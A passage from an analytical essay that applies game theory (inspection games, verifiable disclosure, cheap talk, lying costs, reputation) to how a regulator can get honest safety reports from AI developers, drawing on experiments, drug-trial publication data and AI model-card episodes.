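In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction about fines with 196 subjects in Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check for theft and earned 10 for catching one. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and a second experiment reversed the order. Because the inspectors' payoffs never changed, theory predicts a theft rate of 50% throughout. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

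| | Predicted | Low fine first | High fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors cut back when the fine went up, as the theory predicts but Becker's analysis does not. But they cut back much too little to offset the higher fine, so theft fell as well. Rauhut's *Crime and Punishment* (2006), an early analysis of the data, reports that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

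The thieves weren't calculating very closely either. With the high fine and an inspection rate between 31% and 40%, thieves lost about 3 to 5 points per theft on average, yet more than a third of the subjects stole. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the results in a simulation by making decisions about half random. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) fitted a learning model to the experiment and found that people adapt only slowly.

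A high fine may therefore deter lying as long as the regulator is slow to cut its audits. Fifteen rounds in a laboratory leave little time to learn that inspections rarely find anything, but an agency that defends its budget every year has longer to learn this and may then cut its audits.

Who receives the fine matters in experiments too. Standard theory predicts that fines deter when the inspector collects them. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied a game in which theory predicts deterrence and found that fines did deter.

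Ishikawa and Fontanari find a different way for the size of the fine to affect crime. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the mixed equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. Crime is more likely to disappear if the fine is either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and least likely to disappear if the fine is in between. When inspectors are very scarce relative to citizens, the size of the fine again has no effect. These results depend on the assumption that players only copy, so a behaviour nobody practises can never return. But a developer can think of lying without seeing a rival do it, so misreporting could return after it had disappeared.

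### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to AI companies that must delete personal data on request. Deleting the records isn't enough, because a model trained on them is still influenced by them. Machine unlearning reduces that influence without retraining the model from scratch, but doing this thoroughly makes the model perform worse, so the company is tempted to do it badly.

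In this game the company chooses how much influence to leave behind, ε, and the auditor chooses how many independent tests to run, m. If false alarms are negligible, the probability of detection is about 1 − e^(−mε). With three tests, the auditor catches a company that leaves ε = 0.5 about 78% of the time, but one that leaves ε = 0.1 only 26% of the time. A company that fails any test pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. The detection probability depends on how badly the company has behaved, unlike d in the running example.

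Lin and colleagues compare an auditor that keeps the number of tests secret with one that announces it first. Announcing is usually better for the auditor and never worse, because it could announce the same number it would have chosen in secret.

Committing to a number of tests in advance may not make the public better off. This auditor values fine revenue as well as compliance, and if it cares enough about the revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret. The company then unlearns less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to catch, so the auditor collects its fines at a lower cost. Commitment helps an auditor achieve its own goals, whether or not they match the public's. Letting an agency keep its fines can therefore help if it cannot commit, because the fines give it a reason to audit, but can do harm if the agency is able to commit.

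Lin and colleagues also find that when fines are high and there are already many deletion requests, the auditor should test less as more requests arrive, because careless unlearning is easy to spot. They point out that China, which has steep fines, has made its audits less frequent, while some European countries have increased theirs. This comparison is weak evidence for the finding because China and Europe differ in many other ways.

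In their simulations with a fine of 20, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41% across a range of cases. The model being unlearned was a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, and no real auditor or company took part.

### What could bind a regulator

A legislature can remove the regulator's discretion by making audits a legal duty, as Illinois has done with an annual audit. The crudest such duty is to audit every "safe" report. In the example, this costs 32 per developer, which is more than the 10 of a well-designed lottery but less than the 42 lost under discretion. It beats discretion whenever an audit costs less than 250. It also needs no lottery, and anyone can check whether the regulator has complied.

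A statute can fix the number of audits more easily than their quality. An agency that must audit a developer but expects to find nothing can comply by sending two junior staff for an afternoon. If that brings the detection probability below 0.25, the audits deter nobody.

Another method is to give the agency money that it may spend only on audits. The regulator stops auditing because it has better uses for the 40, and a ring-fenced budget removes most of those uses. Suppose the agency then treats an audit as costing 4 instead of 40. In the mixed equilibrium only 2% of dangerous developers lie, and the total loss drops from 42 to about 13, even with every audit counted at its full cost of 40. The budget must also cover the spare audits that rule out the equilibrium in which everyone lies. That money goes unspent in a normal year and will look like waste to whoever sets the next budget, so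 it must be protected from them too.

Even without a law, concern for its reputation can help keep the regulator auditing. Suppose developers stay honest as long as the regulator keeps to its audit rate, and return to the mixed equilibrium for a year if it stops. Stopping saves the regulator 10 per developer this year but loses it 32 the next. It will keep auditing if it gives next year's outcome at least a third of the weight of this year's. Most agencies should give it that much weight, though a minister a few months from an election might not.

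However, secret audits don't build the regulator's reputation, because developers must be able to see whether it has kept its word. With only a few developers, even published audit figures are weak evidence. If five developers report "safe" and the regulator audits each with a probability of 0.3125, it will audit none of them in about 15% of years by chance, so a year without audits doesn't show whether the regulator broke its promise. Choosing whom to audit by public lottery would let developers check.

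## If a developer can withhold evidence but not forge it, what does silence reveal?

If developers held verifiable evidence, such as test logs that nobody can alter, a regulator might need neither audits nor fines. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, developers with such evidence will disclose all of it even if no law requires them to.

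### How secrecy unravels

Suppose every system has a safety score between 0 and 100, and all scores are equally likely. Each developer knows its system's score and can either prove it or stay silent. It wants the regulator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator's best estimate of any score would be the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would therefore do better to prove it. Once they have done so, only developers below 50 are still silent, and their average is 25. Those between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the average of those still silent to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when the regulator takes silence to mean a score of zero.

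*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers sellers who make claims that buyers can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product, but may not misreport it. Another of its examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. Milgrom's salesman can also be vague. Similarly, a developer whose system scores 95 could truthfully say that it scores "at least 60". But a buyer who can tell that something is missing should adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and assume that the salesman withholds only what is very unfavourable. A sceptical regulator would treat "at least 60" as 60, so the developer does better to report the 95.

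In the running example, a developer that can prove its system safe does so, and the regulator blocks all the others. The public gets 320 on average, as much as if the regulator knew everything, and nobody pays for an audit or pays a fine.

For this to work, the developer must have the evidence and the regulator must know that it does. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the regulator must draw the sceptical conclusion from silence and act on it. (Claims without evidence don't unravel like this, because a developer with a score of 10 can claim 90 as easily as anyone else.)

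If disclosure does a developer little harm, only those with low scores stay silent. Suppose proving a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers scoring below 20 then stay silent. Their average score is 10, so a developer with a score of exactly 20 gets 10 whether it discloses or not. If the harm equals 50 points, nobody discloses anything. For an AI developer, publishing the details of a test for biological weapons knowledge could help attackers, and publishing its test methods could help rivals. Showing the results to a regulator in confidence is less risky, so a regulator can reasonably be more suspicious of silence than the public can.

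### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye studied why managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change what the firm earns. In his model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

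The same thing happens with safety scores. Let e be the probability that a developer holds proof of its score, and t the score at which it doesn't care whether it discloses. The silent developers include all those without proof, who make up a share 1 − e of the total and average 50. They also include those hiding a score below t, who make up a share et/100 and average t/2. The regulator reads silence as the average of everyone who stays silent, and for a developer at the threshold that average must equal t:

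t = [50(1 − e) + (t/2)(et/100)] / [(1 − e) + et/100]

The solution is t = 100√(1 − e) / (1 + √(1 − e)).

| Probability that a developer holds evidence (e) | Developers with evidence stay silent below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

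The regulator gains most by removing its last doubts about whether a developer has evidence. Raising e, the probability that it does, from zero to 0.5 lowers the regulator's estimate of a silent developer's score from 50 to 41, but raising e from 0.9 to 1 lowers the estimate from 24 to zero. If one developer in a hundred has no evidence, developers with scores below 9 can withhold theirs, and the regulator can't tell which silent developers have something to hide.

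These doubts also hurt honest developers. At e = 0.9, developers without evidence have an average score of 50, but the regulator treats each of them as a 24.

In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), Jung and Kwon added bad news from an outside source to the model. Suppose that e is 0.5 and that an accident proves a silent developer's score to be no higher than 60. The disclosure threshold drops from 41 to 25. A developer with a score of 35 will now disclose it to show that the result is not as bad as people fear, which also reveals that it had the evidence all along. A regulator can therefore learn from the timing of a disclosure as well as from its content.

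In the running example, suppose the law sets no fine and only safe developers can have proof of safety. If none of them has it, auditing every developer gives the public 240 per developer. If half of the safe developers have proof, 40 developers in a hundred disclose it and 60 stay silent, 20 of them dangerous. The regulator does best to audit all 60, and the public gets 256. If nine in ten of the safe developers have proof, only 28 stay silent, and 20 of those are dangerous. Auditing them is no longer worthwhile, so the regulator blocks all 28, including eight with safe systems, and the public gets 288. Verifiable evidence is therefore especially useful to a regulator whose fines are too low to deter lying.

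### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also fails if people aren't suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

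In practice, the senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. What they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 is one point too high.

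Such a mistake also changes what developers disclose. Suppose that 90% of developers hold evidence, but the regulator assigns silent developers a score of 50, the average for all developers, instead of 24. Everyone with a score below 50 will stay silent. The silent developers will average about 30, so the regulator will overestimate them by about 20 points.

The experiment's subjects played for small sums, and a regulator's staff should be warier than they were. But the finding about feedback is still worrying, because a regulator seldom learns what a silent developer was hiding. Occasional audits of silent developers would provide that feedback.

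Forcing senders to report doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. A sender could give the number plainly or as a string of up to twenty numbers for the receiver to add up. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes.

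In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, as the theory suggests. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about dressings without them.

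### Unpublished drug trials

Medicine offers a rare chance to compare the evidence companies published with the evidence they had. Drug companies must submit their trials to the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when they apply to sell a drug, but for a long time they could choose which trials to publish in journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

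| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA considered only 51% of the full set of 74 trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

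Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not gone well. A doctor who knew that one of these trials had taken place, but could find no publication, would therefore have been right to assume that the result was poor, though most doctors had no easy way to know about the trial. The 11 trials that companies published as if they were positive are harder to deal with, because a reader who finds a paper has no obvious reason to look for missing results.

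Companies may not have been responsible for every missing trial, since journals also prefer positive results. But selective publication on this scale shows that silence can last for years, even when those who stay silent have a lot to hide and educated readers have good reason to be curious.

A public register addresses this problem. If a company must list a trial before it starts, everyone knows that evidence should exist, which brings e close to one. Since 2007, American law has required most such trials to be registered and many of their results to be reported. In 2022, Turner and colleagues found that journals had openly reported nearly half of the unfavourable trials of four newer antidepressants, compared with 3 in 36 before. The rest were still missing or misleadingly presented, and the register may not explain all of the improvement, because other things changed too.

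### Choosing not to look

The law could simply require developers to disclose everything they know, but a developer can comply by not finding out.

In the running example, suppose the developer starts out knowing no more than the regulator, so both put the probability of danger at 0.2. The developer can run a test, at a cost of 10, that shows for certain whether the danger is real. The law requires the developer to disclose any result but does not require it to test.

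A developer that hasn't tested its system has nothing to disclose. The regulator will allow the release anyway, because releasing an untested system is worth 120 to the public on average. The developer therefore earns 100 for certain by not testing. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of earning 100 and pays 10 for the test, for an expected profit of 70. No developer tests, and 20 of every 100 systems that go on sale are dangerous. Making the test free wouldn't change this, because the expected profit from testing would still be only 80.

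Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary. The regulator can assume that any silent developer has tested its system and got a bad result, and can block it. A developer that hasn't tested then earns nothing, so every developer tests, those with good results disclose them, and the public gets 320. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that sellers skip the test only when disclosure is mandatory. If everyone obeys a duty to disclose, a developer that reports no results can't have tested, so the regulator has no reason to suspect it of hiding a bad result.

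But voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee the good outcome. If the regulator believes that nobody tests, it will treat a silent developer as average and release its system, so nobody has a reason to test. Both outcomes are equilibria. A regulator could rule out the bad one by refusing to release any untested system, but it would have to commit to that rule, since each refusal leaves the public worse off by 120 on average. If 40% of systems were dangerous instead of 20%, it would refuse even without a commitment. Developers would then test whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and a duty to disclose would do no damage.

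The developer may also suspect a problem before it tests. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the law makes her show buyers the surveyor's report, she may prefer not to commission a survey, so that buyers take her house for an ordinary unsurveyed one. Owners of better houses may commission surveys they don't need to distinguish themselves from owners like her.

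This suggests a way to make the worried developers test. Suppose that a third of developers privately put the danger at 50% and the rest put it at 5%, which still averages 20%. If the regulator releases untested systems, nobody tests, and the worried developers would lose most by doing so. If the regulator also rewards a good result with faster approval worth 20, the confident developers expect 0.95 × 120 − 10 = 104 from testing, compared with 100 without it, so they test. Only the worried developers are then left untested. Their systems have a 50% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator blocks them until they test too. A modest reward can therefore start unravelling among developers who would otherwise avoid testing, as long as the regulator can see who has tested.

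### When to require disclosure

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares mandatory and voluntary disclosure for firms that sell to consumers. Each firm can pay to test how harmful its product is, and testing costs some firms less than others. Under mandatory disclosure, a good result attracts customers and a bad one drives them away. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can withhold a bad result, so testing is worth more to it, and more firms test. Consumers then see more good news, but the bad news stays hidden. Which rule is better depends on what the extra tests cost and on whether the extra good news is worth more to consumers than the hidden bad news would have been.

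Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In its model, sellers who can stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and a duty to disclose gives them the right incentive. But Bar-Gill and Porat point out that this result assumes the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer and has all the bargaining power, so that it captures the full value of what it learns. An AI developer does not capture the full value of its tests. In the running example, a test that stops a dangerous release saves the public 1,000 and costs the developer a sale worth 100.

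| Situation | Rule that does better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already hold the evidence | Mandatory disclosure | There is no testing left to discourage |
| Testing is costly and good news is what matters | Often voluntary disclosure | More developers test, and they publish good results themselves |
| Testing is costly and bad news is what matters | Mandatory disclosure with a duty to test | Nobody volunteers bad news, and a duty to disclose alone discourages testing |
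| Firms compensate customers for all harm | Neither | Customers no longer need to know the risk |

The last row comes from Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was. The analysis assumes that the firm can pay and that money can make up for the harm. If firms are liable only when they have been careless, the choice between the rules matters again.

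A safety regulator mostly wants bad news, which favours requiring developers both to test and to disclose what they find. In theory, bad news can still be useful when disclosure is voluntary, because a developer that finds a fault may repair it before release without telling anyone. Bar-Gill and Porat count such repairs in favour of voluntary disclosure.

They also consider a compromise in which the seller must reveal what it knows, but only after the sale. The seller then has less reason to avoid testing than if it had to disclose before the sale. The equivalent in AI would be to let a developer release its system before submitting its test results. That could suit products with small, reversible faults, but a dangerous model could cause harm before the results arrived.

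A regulator that can ask questions may not be able to choose between voluntary and mandatory disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a right to stay silent means little if a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a true answer. The European Commission can ask AI developers that question and fine those that mislead it. Each such request turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure, which tempts developers not to investigate.

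A duty to test removes that temptation, but someone has to specify the tests. Polinsky and Shavell describe American rules that require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to run a 30-minute fire test but not a test for toxic smoke. An AI developer under a similar duty could run the required tests and avoid all others. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a 1982 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding found that compulsory testing can leave people better or worse off.

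Letting developers choose their own tests also has drawbacks. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail certificates. A planner can improve on this by raising the pass mark. This is an argument for a safety regulator to set the pass mark itself and to ask for scores as well as pass/fail results.

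### Missing tests in AI reports

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer usually summarises its safety tests. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety but had not published a card because it considered the release experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Google published a short card in April, but TechCrunch reported that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's plan for detecting dangerous capabilities (*Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, 2025).

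In the technical report that Google published later that year, the model was below every capability level that Google treats as critical, although it had passed an early-warning threshold in tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks. An extremely sceptical reader would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the earlier silence that the model had done as badly as possible. A delay followed by a mediocre result is roughly what one would expect if disclosure is burdensome, since a developer with such a result has little reason to hurry. But a company racing to release its model might have been just as slow to publish an excellent result.

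When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a separate safety report because the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had run few tests or had run many and withheld the results, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

Google's omission was easier to notice because the company had said in advance which dangers it would test for. A register of planned tests would make omissions by any developer easier to notice. If a developer lists ten tests before running them and later reports seven, the regulator knows that three are missing and can ask for them or assume the worst. A visible redaction similarly shows readers that something is missing. The register would have to record every run of a test, or a developer could repeat one until the model passed and report only the last attempt. The regulator would also need to set a minimum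 list of tests, or a developer could easily avoid missing results by registering very few.

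## Can a developer's unverifiable claims carry any information?

A developer can also make claims with no evidence behind them. It might tell the regulator that its staff have seen no sign of deception in a new model, or that it would never release a system it thought dangerous. Whether the regulator can learn anything from such claims depends on what the developer wants the regulator to do.

### When every developer wants a release

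In the running example, every developer wants a release, so without audits, fines or proofs they all report "safe". More detail or a more cautious tone wouldn't help, because any developer can copy those too. The regulator therefore has to act on its prior belief, approving everyone if q, the probability of danger, is below about 0.29 and blocking everyone otherwise.

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
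| Regulator's decision | Approve everyone | Block everyone |
| Public gets, per developer | 120 | 0 |
| Public would get if the regulator knew everything | 320 | 240 |
| Loss to each developer with a safe system | 0 | 100 |
| Gain to each developer with a dangerous system | 100 | 0 |

When the regulator approves everyone, the public bears the whole loss, which averages 200 per developer. Developers with safe systems lose nothing, so they have little reason to campaign for better checks. When the regulator blocks everyone, each developer with a safe system loses a release worth 100, and the public loses the 400 it would have gained from that system. These developers would then pay to prove that their systems are safe. Industry support for audits may therefore depend on how worried the regulator already is.

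Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who alone knows her ability and can say anything about it without any direct penalty. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, misleading the employer would hurt her, so she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim.

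Even a developer that always wants a release can be believable about some things. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, suppose a developer has two systems, each independently dangerous with probability 0.2, and the regulator will allow only one release. If the developer names the safer one, that system is dangerous only if both are, which has probability 0.04. The public's average payoff then rises from 120 to 344.

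But the developer will name the dangerous system if it is slightly more capable and would sell for slightly more. Wolitzky raises the same doubt about equilibria of this kind in general, because even a slight preference between the outcomes could determine what the sender says.

### Why vague claims can be credible

A developer may share some of the regulator's interests, since a disaster would hurt the developer too. It might want some restrictions, but looser ones than the regulator wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed party can communicate when the two sides' interests only partly agree.

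Suppose each system's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator decides how widely to allow each release, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants that number to match the system's safety. The developer wants it to be higher than the system's safety by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wanted.

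Let b be 0.1. The regulator can't rely on exact claims, because if it believed them, a developer with a system at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the developer would claim 0.7 instead.

Now suppose that developers use only two messages, "low" for systems below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The regulator responds to each message with the average for that group, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer with a system at 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "low" leaves it 0.15 short, but saying "high" would overshoot by 0.35, so it says "low". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Farrell and Rabin explain that vague talk can be credible because the only exaggerations available are too large to be tempting.

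With two messages, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, the "low" group disappears and the developer conveys nothing. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. At 0.05, for example, three messages are possible, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages always sort systems into ranges like these. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of their proofs and repaired it, but the theorem itself was correct.)

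With a bias of 0.1, the two messages remove 63% of the regulator's average squared error. The developer also loses on average when the regulator guesses badly, so before it knows how safe its system will be, it too benefits from being believable.

This is one reason why a developer might say that a model is "below the threshold" instead of giving an exact estimate of the risk. Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below every capability level Google treats as critical was coarse in this way. Other possible reasons are that tests are imprecise and that details can help attackers. In the theoretical model, a regulator limited to two groups would divide them at 0.5, but the developer's bias moves the line down to 0.3. The regulator therefore has reason to be cautious about the reassuring message, which covers 70% of systems, including some that the regulator would have put in the other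 group.

The regulator may not learn even this much. If it ignores developers' claims, they have no reason to make those claims informative, so it is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and want the same thing. It is more plausible between a regulator and a developer in a race, because the developer's bias could easily be above 0.25.

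Signals that anyone could send do convey information in some markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Sellers in a hurry seem to use round prices to show that they will accept less. The signal works because patient sellers don't want the lower offers it brings. In the running example, by contrast, developers with safe systems and developers with dangerous ones want the same thing.

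### Other audiences and other developers

A developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and the regulator to think it is ordinary. In private, the developer can tell each of them whatever suits its interests, so neither should believe what it says. A public statement can be more credible because both hear it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of experiments also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which a sender can be honest in public even though neither listener could trust it in private.

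For example, suppose that a developer gains 100 if the regulator thinks its model is ordinary and leaves it unrestricted. If investors think the model is powerful, the developer gains 150 when they are right but only 50 when they are wrong, because a developer with an ordinary model has less use for the money. If it could speak to each audience privately, every developer would tell the regulator that its model is ordinary and tell investors that it is powerful. If it must make a single public claim, a developer with a powerful model says "powerful", because 150 is more than 100, and a developer with an ordinary model says "ordinary", because 100 is more than 50.

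Public claims about how much AI speeds up a company's own research, such as Anthropic's, reach both audiences in this way. But they reveal the truth only if the two audiences give the developer opposing incentives of roughly the right strength. If investors' enthusiasm were worth 150 to a developer regardless of what its model could do, every developer would claim to have a powerful model.

The regulator could also ask two developers about a danger that both understand, such as a flaw in a training method they share, and block both if their answers differ. Blume and colleagues discuss models in which a decision-maker gets the truth from two experts in this way. In the running example, honesty is then an equilibrium, because a developer that contradicts an honest rival only gets itself blocked. But it is also an equilibrium for both to tell the same lie, which earns each of them 100 when the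 danger is real.

### When a lie may come to light later

Talk stops being free if a lie can be punished later. After a release, an accident, a leaked file or a whistleblower might show that the developer knew about the danger. Suppose this happens with probability w, and that the developer then pays the fine F but keeps what it earned from the release. Lying yields V − wF on average and honesty yields zero, so the developer is honest if

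wF ≥ V

With a fine of 300 and a release worth 100, the chance w that a lie is discovered after release must be at least one third to deter lying. An audit before release needs only a 25% chance of exposing the lie, because a developer that is caught loses the release as well as paying the fine. If the fine were below 100, discovery after release would deter nobody, even if every lie came out. Delay weakens the deterrent further. A developer that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a fine of 300 due in five years as a fine of 186 today, so w would have to be at least 54%.

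Discovering lies after release can still reduce the number of audits needed. If one in five lies that escape an audit is discovered this way, the regulator needs to audit only 15% of "safe" reports instead of 31%.

However, an accident shows only that the system was dangerous. To punish a lie, the regulator must also prove that the developer knew its statement was false, and a corrected account like the one OpenAI gave Services Australia doesn't prove that. A regulator could avoid this problem by fining every false statement, but it would then also punish developers who, like the regulator, didn't know the truth.

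Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost might be a penalty after a random check, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying, and it rises faster as the lie gets bigger. In the equilibria he studies, almost everyone exaggerates, but the exaggeration doesn't mislead anyone.

Suppose every developer adds 10 points to its system's safety score. The regulator learns to subtract 10. A developer that honestly reports a 70 is then treated as a 60, so it has to exaggerate to be understood. Developers with scores above 90 can't add the full 10 points, so they all claim 100. Similarly, the regulator in Kartik's model can work out the exact scores of the less safe systems but can't tell the safest ones apart. This is better for a safety regulator than the reverse, because it mostly needs to identify the dangerous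 systems.

As developers lose less by lying, more of them make the highest claims. Kartik extends the model to let the sender be vague or silent. When the sender's and receiver's interests are far apart, very large losses from lying lead to the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, and no losses lead to babbling, where messages carry no information. Most statements to a regulator fall between these extremes, and the regulator can make them more honest by making false statements easier to expose. A flat fine for any false report fits the model less well, because a developer that has decided to lie might as well tell the most profitable lie.

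### Reputation

A developer that deals with the regulator every year might stay honest to protect its reputation. In the running example, though, losing that reputation would not reduce its earnings. At q = 0.2 the regulator approves even developers it doesn't believe, so a discredited developer earns 100 a year, while an honest one, which admits when its system is dangerous, earns 80.

Reputation matters only if the regulator treats a developer it has caught lying worse than one it knows nothing about. It might conclude that a developer caught lying is also careless, and that half of its systems are dangerous. That share is well above 0.29, so the regulator would want to block them all.

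Suppose the regulator permanently stops trusting a developer it catches lying. If being trusted is worth 80 a year to the developer, and it gives each year's profit 90% of the weight of the year before, then staying trusted is worth 80 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 720. The developer won't lie about a release worth 100 if at least 14% of lies are discovered. If half are discovered, it will stay honest about any release worth up to 360. But it will lie about a release worth 1,000 even if it is certain to be caught afterwards.

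Reputation therefore fails to keep a developer honest when one lie would gain it more than everything it expects to earn later. A company close to bankruptcy may be in this position, and so may one that believes its next system will put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Such a developer's record would give no warning, because ten honest reports about releases worth 100 show only that lying wasn't worthwhile when 100 was at stake.

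### People lie less than theory predicts

In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody can check an individual report, but the experimenters know what the average of honest reports should be. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. It put all the results on one scale, described on the paper's website, where honest reporting scores 0 and always reporting the most profitable outcome scores 1. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes 500-fold made little difference.

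Blume and colleagues report that people are also more honest than theory predicts in games with a listener. Cai and Wang ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias so large that talk should have conveyed nothing. Senders told the truth more often than predicted, but receivers believed them more than they should have. Average earnings were close to the prediction, so neither side gained from the extra honesty. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers described an asset's quality to buyers, who often believed optimistic claims and paid more than the asset was worth. A regulator could make the same mistake if it relied on developers to be somewhat honest without knowing how honest.

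Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. A company has these motives only through its staff, and it can divide the work so that they have little effect. If one employee runs the test, another summarises it, and an executive who has seen only the summary signs the report, each can feel honest even if the report is misleading.

People may also become less honest with practice. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, some senders began by recommending what was best for the receiver at their own expense. After forty rounds, almost all of them recommended what was best for themselves or imitated someone else to avoid being identified. A company that reports to regulators every quarter also gets repeated practice, with help from lawyers.

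A regulator could try to restore the personal motive by requiring the people who ran the tests to sign the results. To misreport, they would then have to lie in their own names, though they would still depend on the developer for their jobs.

### Reasoning that a reviewer can spot-check

A long safety argument is still cheap talk if nobody can check any of it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a format for AI agents that have to explain their decisions to one another. An agent attaches to its proposal a few claims in a fixed form, such as "the risk is within the limit", and a sentence or two of explanation. A reviewer checks some of the claims at random and rejects doubtful proposals that include no claims. Bańka and Chudziak call the resulting behaviour an explanatory equilibrium, although they don't present it as an equilibrium in the strict game-theoretic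 sense.

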